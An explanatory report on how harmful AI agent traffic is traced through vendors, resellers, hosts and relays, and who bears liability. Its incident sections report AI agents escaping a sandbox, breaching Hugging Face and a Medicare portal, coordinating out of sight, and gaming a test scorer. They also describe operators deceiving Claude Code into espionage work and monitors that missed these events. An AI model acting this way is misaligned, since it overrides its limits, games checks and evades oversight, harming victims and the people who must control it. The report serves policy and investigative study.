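# Tracing harmful AI agent traffic and assigning liability for it

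## What companies stand between an AI agent's operator and the person it harms?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, filling in web forms or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls its instructions and tools. When an agent does harm, the victim can usually see the act but cannot tell who the operator is. Attribution means linking the act to an account at some company, and then to the person or firm behind that account. Liability is the separate question of whether the operator or one of the companies whose services the agent used has to pay for the damage.

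Half a dozen companies can stand between an agent's operator and the person the agent harms. An agent needs a model to decide what to do and an internet-connected machine to do it from, and the operator can buy each from a different supplier.

### The parties

Some operators write the agent's program themselves. Others use an agent platform, a company that supplies the program and often runs it. Voice-agent platforms, for example, connect a language model to speech software and telephone lines. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives scammers most of what they need ready-made.

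The model usually runs elsewhere, hosted by a model vendor that answers requests from customers' programs over the internet and charges each request to an account. The vendor is often also the developer, the company that trained the model, as with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, hosts Anthropic's Claude models for its own customers. There may also be a reseller between the operator and the vendor, which buys access to models and resells it under its own accounts. OpenRouter, for example, gives its customers a single entry point to models from many vendors.

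A hosting provider rents out the server the agent runs on, and network companies carry the agent's traffic to the site or person at the other end. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the party at the other end the recipient, meaning someone who is affected by an AI's action but had no part in producing it.

One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The names of the roles also vary. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the company that Reed and colleagues call the developer, and "deployer" for the party they call the user, who is closest to an agent's operator. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm between the developer and the user that adapts the model for a particular use. A rule about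 "deployers" can therefore bind different companies depending on which definition its drafters used.

### Two paths from one program

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The agent's program sends the model's vendor the operator's instruction and a list of "tools", which are operations the program can perform. The model replies with a structured request to use one of them, such as "submit this form with these values". The program carries out the operation and sends the result back in its next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

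Two streams of traffic therefore leave the program:

- Model requests: agent's program → reseller, if there is one → model vendor
- Actions: agent's program → hosting provider → network → site or person acted on

The program's traffic with the vendor is separate from its traffic with the victim, and the two meet only at the program, which the operator controls. The vendor never contacts the victim, and what reaches the victim doesn't have to include the vendor's name.

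The same company is sometimes on both paths. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, web page retrieval and code execution, on its own servers, so it makes the outgoing connection when an agent uses them. An agent platform that runs the program for its customers is also on both paths. But Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves, so the split is the normal case, at least for Anthropic.

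### A refund fraud, step by step

Suppose a man uses a new email address and a prepaid card to open an account with a reseller and rent a small server. He installs an agent on the server and points it at an online lamp shop. The shop's order numbers run in sequence, and for claims under $40 it immediately sends store credit to whatever email address the claimant gives. The man tells the agent to file claims for broken lamps, using a new name and story each time.

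The program sends this instruction to the reseller, which forwards it to the model vendor under the reseller's own account. The model composes a claim and asks the program to submit it. That request goes back through the reseller to the rented server, which connects to the shop's website and fills in the form. The shop's page displays a question about the damage. The program copies the question into its next model request, the model writes an answer, and the shop issues the credit. By morning the shop has received 600 claims and paid 410 of them, for a total of about $14,000.

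Every company on the two paths now holds some record of the night.

| Company | What its records would show | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The 600 claims, the time of each, the server's internet address, the email addresses that received credit | Any sign of the reseller, the vendor or the operator's accounts; proof that software wrote the claims |
| Network companies | At most, traffic between the server's address and the shop's | The text of encrypted traffic; the name of whoever rents the server |
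| Hosting provider | The account that rents the server, its payment details, possibly the server's connections to both the shop and the reseller | The text of the claims and of the model requests |
| Reseller | The customer's account and payment details, the time and size of each request | By default, the text of requests and answers; anything the program did afterwards |
| Model vendor | The instruction, the drafted claims and the shop's replies, all under the reseller's account | The reseller's customer; the server's dealings with the shop, except as the program reported them |
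| Developer, if a separate company | Usually nothing about this agent | All of the above |

Chocron and colleagues call the central problem the observability gap. The victim's side can see what the agent does, the vendor can see the model calls behind it, and neither can see both. This happened in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found the attack, OpenAI separately found odd behaviour in one of its own tests, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected. Human attackers also leave scattered evidence, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, but agents act faster and can cause harm that no operator intended.

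A reseller splits the evidence again. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the protection of others requires it, and these may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses. The reseller OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as its length and timing, but not the text, unless the customer opts in or an exception applies, for example for suspected child abuse material. With companies like these in the lamp case, the vendor would have the fraudulent claims but not the fraudster's account, which only the reseller would have. They would have to match request times or some shared identifier to link the two. A relay, an unauthorised reseller that pools accounts, has strong reasons not to help with this.

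Even the vendor's half of the record may not exist. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse logs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. It doesn't share the content with Anthropic in either case, so the developer's row in the table is nearly empty.

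The hosting provider is in a better position than the observability gap suggests. The action path and the model path meet on its machine, so its traffic records could show one server communicating with both the shop and the reseller in the same minutes. AWS's flow records, for example, list ports, protocol, and packet and byte counts, but no message text. Still, a shop that has the server's address can contact the host directly, and the host has a customer on file. In a case as simple as this one, the action path alone may lead to the operator's account. The model path matters more once the operator hides the server behind other people's machines.

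An internet address can also be weak evidence of who sent the traffic. A rented server often has its own address, but many home or mobile subscribers frequently share one. In *Internet-Facing Server Logging*, a best-practice statement from the body that sets internet standards, Durand (2011) warned that the address alone no longer identifies a customer. The site also needs to log the exact time and the source port, a number that distinguishes connections sharing an address. In a 2018 draft for the same body, O'Reilly found that servers did not routinely log the port. If the lamp shop's server doesn't log it and the fraudster uses a phone, the traffic may be traceable only to a mobile network with thousands of possible customers.

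The discussion so far assumes one agent, but Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes systems in which one company's agent splits a task among other companies' agents, choosing them as it goes. Srinivasan says these handoffs are typically opaque and unlogged. Each handoff adds another program with its own model path and action path, and the firm that started the task may not know which agents took part.

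### Which way is upstream?

Investigators trace an illegal phone call back from the person who answered, asking each telephone company which company handed it the call. They call the direction towards the caller "upstream". For AI agents, upstream means towards the operator. The upstream path runs from the shop through the network and the hosting provider to the operator, or from the model vendor through the reseller to the same operator.

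Writers on AI policy often use "upstream" in the opposite direction from telephone usage. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, arranges the industry in seven stages from chip makers to end users and places chips, cloud computing and data upstream. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* likewise describes customer data as going "upstream" when it goes to the model vendor. A duty to vet "upstream providers" therefore requires vendors to check their resellers under the telephone meaning, but resellers to check their vendors under the AI meaning.

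### Accounts and people

Tracing an act to an account does not by itself identify the person behind it. The lamp fraudster's two accounts lead to an email address and a prepaid card. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide what they call identity binding into two steps: authenticating an identity, and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Logs can supply the link, but the authentication has to come from elsewhere, usually from checks at sign-up. Chan and colleagues observe that some online services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user. They add that the identity need not be public. A company could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal case.

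Many of the identifiers that now accompany requests to AI models deliberately hide who the user is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" for each of their users. It tells them to hash the username or email address first, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same kind of identifier for a service that passes requests to several vendors. OpenRouter, which also passes requests to vendors, sends a hashed identity when a vendor requires one. If an OpenRouter customer supplies no codes for individual users, all of that customer's traffic shares one identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect everyone on the account.

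A hashed code is enough to block one abusive user without blocking the rest, but it can be used to identify that user only if the company that made it can match it to an account and knows who the customer is. OpenAI only advises its business customers on identifying users. It says they should generally require users to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Even a perfect trace can lead to another victim instead of the attacker, because someone who steals a customer's access key can make model requests in that customer's name.

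### Duties to know, to act and to pay

The law can impose three duties on a company in the chain. Under a duty to know, the company must establish who its customer is before anything goes wrong. Under a duty to act, it must respond once it learns of harm, for example by suspending an account, preserving logs or answering an investigator. Under a duty to pay, it must compensate the victim.

A company can owe any of these duties without the others. The host in the lamp case might check its customer's passport, shut the server down within an hour of the shop's complaint, and still owe the shop nothing. A vendor can block a hashed identifier without learning whose it is. If the law holds a firm strictly liable, a court could order it to pay for harm it didn't know about and couldn't have stopped. The duties do affect one another, though. LawAI notes that the threat of having to pay gives companies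 a reason to take precautions, and checking customers is one such precaution. Until some rule moves the loss, the shop is out $14,000 and has to find somebody to claim it from.

Deciding who should pay is harder when nobody meant any harm. Suppose the agent belongs to an honest firm that helps consumers get refunds, and the agent starts inventing claims. Reed and colleagues argue that no party in the chain has all the relevant information, because developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own purposes but may not know about those weaknesses. Unlike the gaps in the table, this ignorance concerns risks before the event, so better logs would not fix it. Because of this ignorance, Reed and colleagues also object to placing the whole burden on one party.

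### When the operator runs the model

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. An operator who runs such an open-weight model on its own machines needs no vendor or reseller. The agent's requests to the model stay within the operator's own equipment, so no outside company has an account or a log for them. If the operator instead uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, this leaves the same records as using any other vendor's model.

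Chocron and colleagues' tracing method plants recognisable content for an agent to read, then has the vendor search its logs for that content. They exclude models that operators run themselves, arguing that even malicious operators want the strongest models and the convenience of a vendor. That is plausible for ambitious attacks, but less so for refund claims on lamps. The hacking agent in their own experiments ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and solved 46 per cent of its attempts at fifteen purpose-built exercises when nothing interfered with its input. Writing refund claims is easier than solving those exercises. An operator content with a small model can run it without a vendor, which puts the whole model path out of an investigator's reach. The shop then has only the action path, which leads to a server's address if the operator rents one or, if the agent runs at home,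 to an address that a whole neighbourhood may share.

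## How are harmful agents traced today?

The lamp shop fraud is a hypothetical example. Three of the best-documented real cases are attacks on the AI platform Hugging Face, on an Australian government health portal, and on about thirty organisations that a state-backed espionage group targeted through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, but in the other two cases the company that ran the model noticed first and then told the victims.

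### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and copied credentials, private code and other internal data. OpenAI, which operated the agents, had set them to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out through a server that supplied their software packages, then broke into Hugging Face using leaked user credentials and flaws in its systems.

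The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | Staff followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
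| 5–7 July | | Staff found that agents had taken over the package server, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered its production systems; it cut off their access on 13 July | Did not know of the attack |
| 16 July | Disclosed the intrusion, source unknown; said it had told law enforcement | |
| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
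| 19 July | | Received an alert about odd activity on its own systems and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Confirmed that OpenAI's evidence matched its own | Found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and made contact |
| 21 July | | Announced that its models were responsible |

By 16 July, Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the break-in, and the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Other AI models helped its staff reconstruct the attack from this log in hours rather than the usual days. The staff could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind it, but not which model the system used, or whether a vendor hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately.

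Network addresses were not much help, because the attack came from a swarm of short-lived machines and sent its commands through public services. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its agents had used four accounts belonging to other people on four outside services. The agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and sent traffic through it, so looking up the address of that traffic would have led an investigator to another victim.

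The companies found the link by telling each other what they had learned from files the agents had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff, still investigating their own alert, found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Hugging Face then reported that the same storage account and the internet name of OpenAI's package server appeared in its evidence, which was enough to connect the two investigations.

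This was nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face shut them out, and only about a day after OpenAI's alert of 19 July. The two companies had been in contact on 17 July but did not link the agents to OpenAI, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and had no reason yet to search its own tests for the source.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) lists the failure of OpenAI's monitoring among the main findings.

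The police were involved early but do not appear to have found the source. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI attributes the identification to its exchange with Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had a criminal complaint open against the attacker, which turned out to be its business partner OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

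Working out why the agents attacked took much more effort than finding out whose they were. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

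Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers who conducted the outside review, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the quality of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. The right-hand column of the timeline therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's evidence independently supports the match of 20 July, but not OpenAI's account of what its staff had noticed in May and June.

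### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. When it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and made the server run its commands. It retrieved both public and non-public files. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

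Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. It dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in Europe and America. (AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, but Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also gives June.) Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the Hugging Face incident prompted that review.

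OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and conceded that it should have told them sooner what it knew so far. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and, according to Bot Mutiny, told the country's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and the prime minister announced the breach two days later.

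The government did not have to trace the agent, because OpenAI reported the breach by email. OpenAI spent almost all of the 84 days between the breach and the email finding the incident in its own records and deciding to report it. Even after the email, the government depended on OpenAI to establish what the agent had done. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew this until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, AsiaOne reported. The government has since opened an inquiry, which is also looking at why its own security agencies missed the breach.

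There might have been no investigation if OpenAI had not gone back through its logs, because a victim who doesn't notice an incident won't try to trace it. OpenAI has disclosed other cases of this kind. In September, ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported unexpected dealings with US government sites. The next month, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more, including two that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

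### The Claude Code espionage campaign, 2025

OpenAI was both vendor and operator in those two cases, so there was no other party to find. In the Claude Code case, the operator was a customer who meant to do harm.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm running defensive tests, and used it for most of the work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

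In this case each target could see at most an attack on itself, while Anthropic, the vendor, could see one group of accounts working through a list of targets and could read the instructions. It could also stop the accounts without knowing who owned them.

Anthropic went further and attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. This identification is much less complete than the one in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic named no individuals. It did not publish its evidence for the attribution, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. It also did not publish the network addresses or other technical traces that would have let organisations it had not contacted search their own logs.

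### What a victim can do without the vendor's help

In all three cases, a company volunteered what it knew. If nobody volunteers information, a victim has to use slower tools that investigators developed for ordinary online crime. The lamp shop could try them in roughly this order.

Tracing would start with the address of the server that sent the claims. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of internet addresses, usually with a contact for complaints. The lookup is free and takes seconds, but it identifies only the hosting provider, not its customer.

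The shop could then send the host an abuse report with the address, the times and a sample of the claims. A diligent host may shut the server down within hours. But hosts generally won't give a stranger a customer's name, and they may be slow to read the report. Even a report as good as OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which described the flaw and offered evidence, went unread for a day and a half.

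To get the name, the shop needs a court or the police. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the host, which means ordering it to hand over records. The process is easier for the police, who need only a subpoena under the Stored Communications Act to get a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment from a provider the act covers. They can also require such a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew that once. They generally need a warrant to get the text of messages.

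Each subpoena reaches only one company. In the lamp case, the host would provide an email address and prepaid card details. A second subpoena, to the email provider, might produce the IP address the man used to open the mailbox, and a third, to the network that assigned that IP address, might produce his name. Payment records could similarly lead from the host to the card's issuer and perhaps to the store that sold the card. Investigators could also trace the stolen credit when someone spends it, since an order for lamps needs a delivery address.

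Tracing an agent often requires records held in another country. Investigators traditionally request these under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the request passes from one government to another and then to a local court. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A model vendor that deletes the text of requests to its model after 30 days would no longer have that text by then, unless someone had asked the vendor to preserve it before it was deleted.

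Governments have created faster ways to get data from companies abroad. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let police in one country seek data directly from companies in the other when investigating serious crimes. Under European Union rules that took effect in August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Only public authorities can use these powers, so the lamp shop would first have to persuade one to take its case.

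### From one case to thousands

The three incidents are weaker evidence than they seem that these tools can handle a single serious case, let alone many. OpenAI cooperated once it realised what had happened, and its case involved no reseller and no customer to identify. Anthropic traced its case only as far as a group. In none of the three did a victim compel an unwilling company to identify an operator. The sample is also biased, because attacks that nobody traced do not lead to published accounts naming the culprit.

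One investigation can cover many harmful acts. The Hugging Face log held about 17,600 actions, and one match between two companies accounted for the whole attack. The lamp shop's 600 claims all came from one server. Software also makes it much easier to search large numbers of records within one company, as both Hugging Face and OpenAI showed.

The steps between companies don't get easier in the same way. Somebody has to write to the host, a judge has to approve the subpoena, and the host has to answer, whether the loss is $14,000 or $14 million. So the ordinary tools work less well against many separate operators, or against one operator who spreads the damage over many victims.

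If the lamp fraudster had sent one claim to each of 600 shops, no shop would have lost more than $40, far less than the $405 fee for filing a civil case in a US federal court. No sensible shop owner would have sued, and none would have had reason to suspect a pattern. The police would probably not have pursued the case either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Even the original lamp shop's $14,000 loss would have been below average.

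Speed is a separate problem, even in single cases. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running their first code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Subpoenas and inboxes checked once a day are too slow to stop an attack like that. While it is happening, victims have to rely on their own defences or on a host or vendor that can cut the agent off. Tracing comes later, and helps to prevent the next attack and to find somebody to pay for the damage.

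When damage is spread thinly over many victims, the model path looks like the better place to start. All 600 claims would pass through one account at the reseller, just as the attacks on some thirty organisations passed through accounts that Anthropic could see. A company that checked its traffic for fraud could find the pattern without a complaint from any shop and block the account the same day. But the block would identify the man only by an email address and a prepaid card, so he could open another account within the hour using new ones.

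## How do resellers and relays hide the customer?

Searching the model path for fraud works best when all of a fraudster's requests pass through one account that somebody is willing to inspect. A relay spreads its customers' requests over many pooled accounts. If the lamp fraudster had bought his access from a relay, the model vendor might have received his 600 claims through 300 accounts, two in each, mixed with other customers' requests, and only the relay could have told that one customer sent them all.

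### Three kinds of reseller

Cloud marketplaces such as AWS's sell access to models alongside servers and storage. AWS is the vendor when it hosts Claude, but like a reseller, it stands between Anthropic and the customer. It bills the customer directly, so it has an account name and payment details. Cloud companies also sell through authorised partners, such as consultancies that manage a client's account, and the partner may know the client better than the cloud company does.

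An open aggregator, such as OpenRouter, lets anyone use many vendors' models through a single account. These are now large businesses. The personal blog gogoduck912 puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in early 2026, five times the October 2025 figure. It also reports that SiliconFlow, a similar service that complies with Chinese rules, claims six million registered users.

A relay does nearly the same technical job as an aggregator. It gives each customer a separate key, forwards each request through one of its accounts and returns the answer. In most coding tools, the customer only has to change one web address to use it. The vendor allows an aggregator to resell access through the accounts it pays for, whereas a relay uses accounts that the vendor believes belong to somebody else.

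| Reseller | What it knows about the customer | What the vendor or developer receives | Standing with the vendor or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Billing account and payment details; for some models, the text of recent requests | In AWS's case, no text of requests to recent Claude models | Authorised |
| Open aggregator | Account, payment details, time and size of each request | The text of requests under the aggregator's account, sometimes with a hashed code for each user | Authorised |
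| Relay | The key it issued, a payment record and often the text of requests | The text of requests, scattered over accounts in other names | Unauthorised |

Even when a vendor permits resale, it may not learn who the customers are. OpenRouter, for example, passes on hashed identifiers. Anthropic treats unauthorised resale as a sign of abuse and can demand proof of identity from the account holder, but on a pooled account, the account holder is not the person making the requests.

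Authorised channels can therefore hide a customer too. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint warning about Chinese AI companies. It lists cloud providers, aggregators and relays among the routes those companies used, and notes that aggregators automatically obscure data about their users. An aggregator has an ordinary reason to do this, since its honest customers want privacy. But it can at least match its codes to accounts when an investigator serves a subpoena.

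### Counting the relays

Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, has counted relays by scanning for the servers they run on. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and the total later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). All but about 60 of the 10,867 ran the same free program or its predecessor.

The scan counts servers, and one reseller can run many of them. A few colleagues sharing a subscription could also run the same software without selling anything. The number of sellers could therefore be far below 80,000. The Information, an American technology news site, put it between thousands and tens of thousands.

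The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11 per cent of them. A remedy that depends on hosts would therefore need hundreds of them to cooperate.

Team Cymru also looked at the traffic of 304 relays hosted by a few providers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than 7. That is about 13 addresses per relay, though a whole office can share one address and one person can use several.

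Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, and they sent 58 times as much data as they got back. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the requests or answers, so they could not tell what the customers were doing. A programmer's agent that sends long files and gets back short corrections would also send more data than it receives. This kind of scan also does not reveal who owns a relay, which accounts it uses or who its customers are. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can check which of their accounts connect from them. That helps a vendor recognise a pooled account but does not help it identify the people using the account.

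### Who sells and who buys

The relay trade exists because Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow their models to be used in China, where many programmers want them. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) attributes the demand to the American models' stronger coding, despite Chinese developers' rapid progress. Sellers operate fairly openly, advertising on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and taking payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay (Feldman, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing building who said that six of its roughly thirty tenants were in this business.

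Much of the press reporting on resellers' prices comes from a single study, which Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, Qian found access to Claude on sale at discounts of up to 90 per cent. Lawfare reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent.

No single company runs the whole trade. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean newspaper column, combines Qian's findings with The Information's to describe the trade's layers. Some businesses supply accounts, some operate the servers, and others replace blocked accounts within 24 hours. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and divide it again for individual users. Each business earns its money from one or two layers, so if a vendor shuts one down, its suppliers and customers remain and another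 business soon replaces it. The commercial sponsors on the relay software's own page are similarly divided. Of the 26, 15 sell access through relays, and most of the others sell supplies to relays.

Relays can sell access at a tenth of the official price partly because they pay far less than that price themselves, for instance by dividing one flat-rate subscription among dozens of people. Qian found that they also make money by selling customers' conversations, which AI companies can use as training data, and by charging for an expensive model but supplying answers from a cheap one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relay services and found one whose supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37 on a medical test on which Google's own service scores nearly 84.

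In May, Qian had no proof that relays were selling conversations systematically. Four months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also accused another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, of running its own relay through a shell company to collect conversations. Anthropic's published evidence for that motive is indirect. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

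Most accounts describe the buyers as people with no interest in harming anyone. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers, developers and hobbyists, as well as resellers. According to Commsrisk, a site about telecommunications fraud, Qian thinks Anthropic has underestimated the market by concentrating on a handful of AI companies. China's Ministry of State Security has warned developers that relays could steal their accounts and monitor their devices, and has advised them to use authorised platforms.

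### What the distillation campaigns reveal about hidden customers

Of all the customers in this market, vendors have tried hardest to identify AI companies. These companies use relays for distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network had managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

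By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that each account had one owner would have attributed competitors' requests to a single company.

Spreading traffic this widely makes each account look ordinary. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account. A person using Claude for light office work might send more. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and the same narrow task repeated tens of thousands of times.

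Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, so a relay does not always hide its customer. In February it cited matching network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

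Those customers were unusually easy to recognise. Each sent at least 150,000 requests for a purpose few others share, and had well-known employees and a public release schedule. Six hundred complaints about broken lamps would contain much less identifying evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusations, because it competes with the companies. It has published its conclusions and selected examples, but not the underlying logs.

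The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September supports the accusations. It names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report, and dates the campaigns to at least late 2024. It lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several vendors and switch routes automatically when one blocks them, and warn that relays "undermine traceability". So even a vendor that links every pooled account on its own service may see only part of one customer's activity. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would respond if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

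Two of the cases involve customers who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed users Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. The requests included surveillance footage, police data and companies' passwords. Forwarding adds another company to trace. If a Moonshot user sent a harmful request, Anthropic would have the text under a relay's account, the relay would know its customer only as Moonshot, and Moonshot would have the user's account.

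### Where the trace stops

An investigator who traces traffic to a pooled account in a vendor's logs can identify the relay, at best. They can identify the customer only if the relay kept records and hands them over.

Relays probably keep records of their customers. The most common relay software can bill each user separately and audit prompts, and relays that sell conversations have to save them first. A relay may therefore hold more evidence than an honest reseller such as OpenRouter, with the customer's account and the text of their requests in one database. Payments could also help identify customers, since WeChat and Alipay require users in China to register under their real names. But Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that this market also uses cryptocurrency, and those payments may not lead to a name.

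Getting the records is the hard part. A relay that cooperated with investigators would lose the customers who use it to hide, and would be admitting that it broke the vendor's terms. If its owner is in Beijing, an American subpoena has little force. Relays with servers in the United States are more exposed, because American police can serve a subpoena or a warrant on the hosting provider. But this takes a lot of work for a case involving $14,000 of store credit. The relay's customer may also be a smaller reseller, and the investigator then has to start again with that business.

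Chinese authorities could compel more. According to 안, who discloses a business tie to MiniMax, The Information reported that China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's September report and then sent officials to DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안 suggests that the regulator was worried about sensitive Chinese data reaching American servers. The regulator would not have the same reason to act over a foreign shopkeeper's losses.

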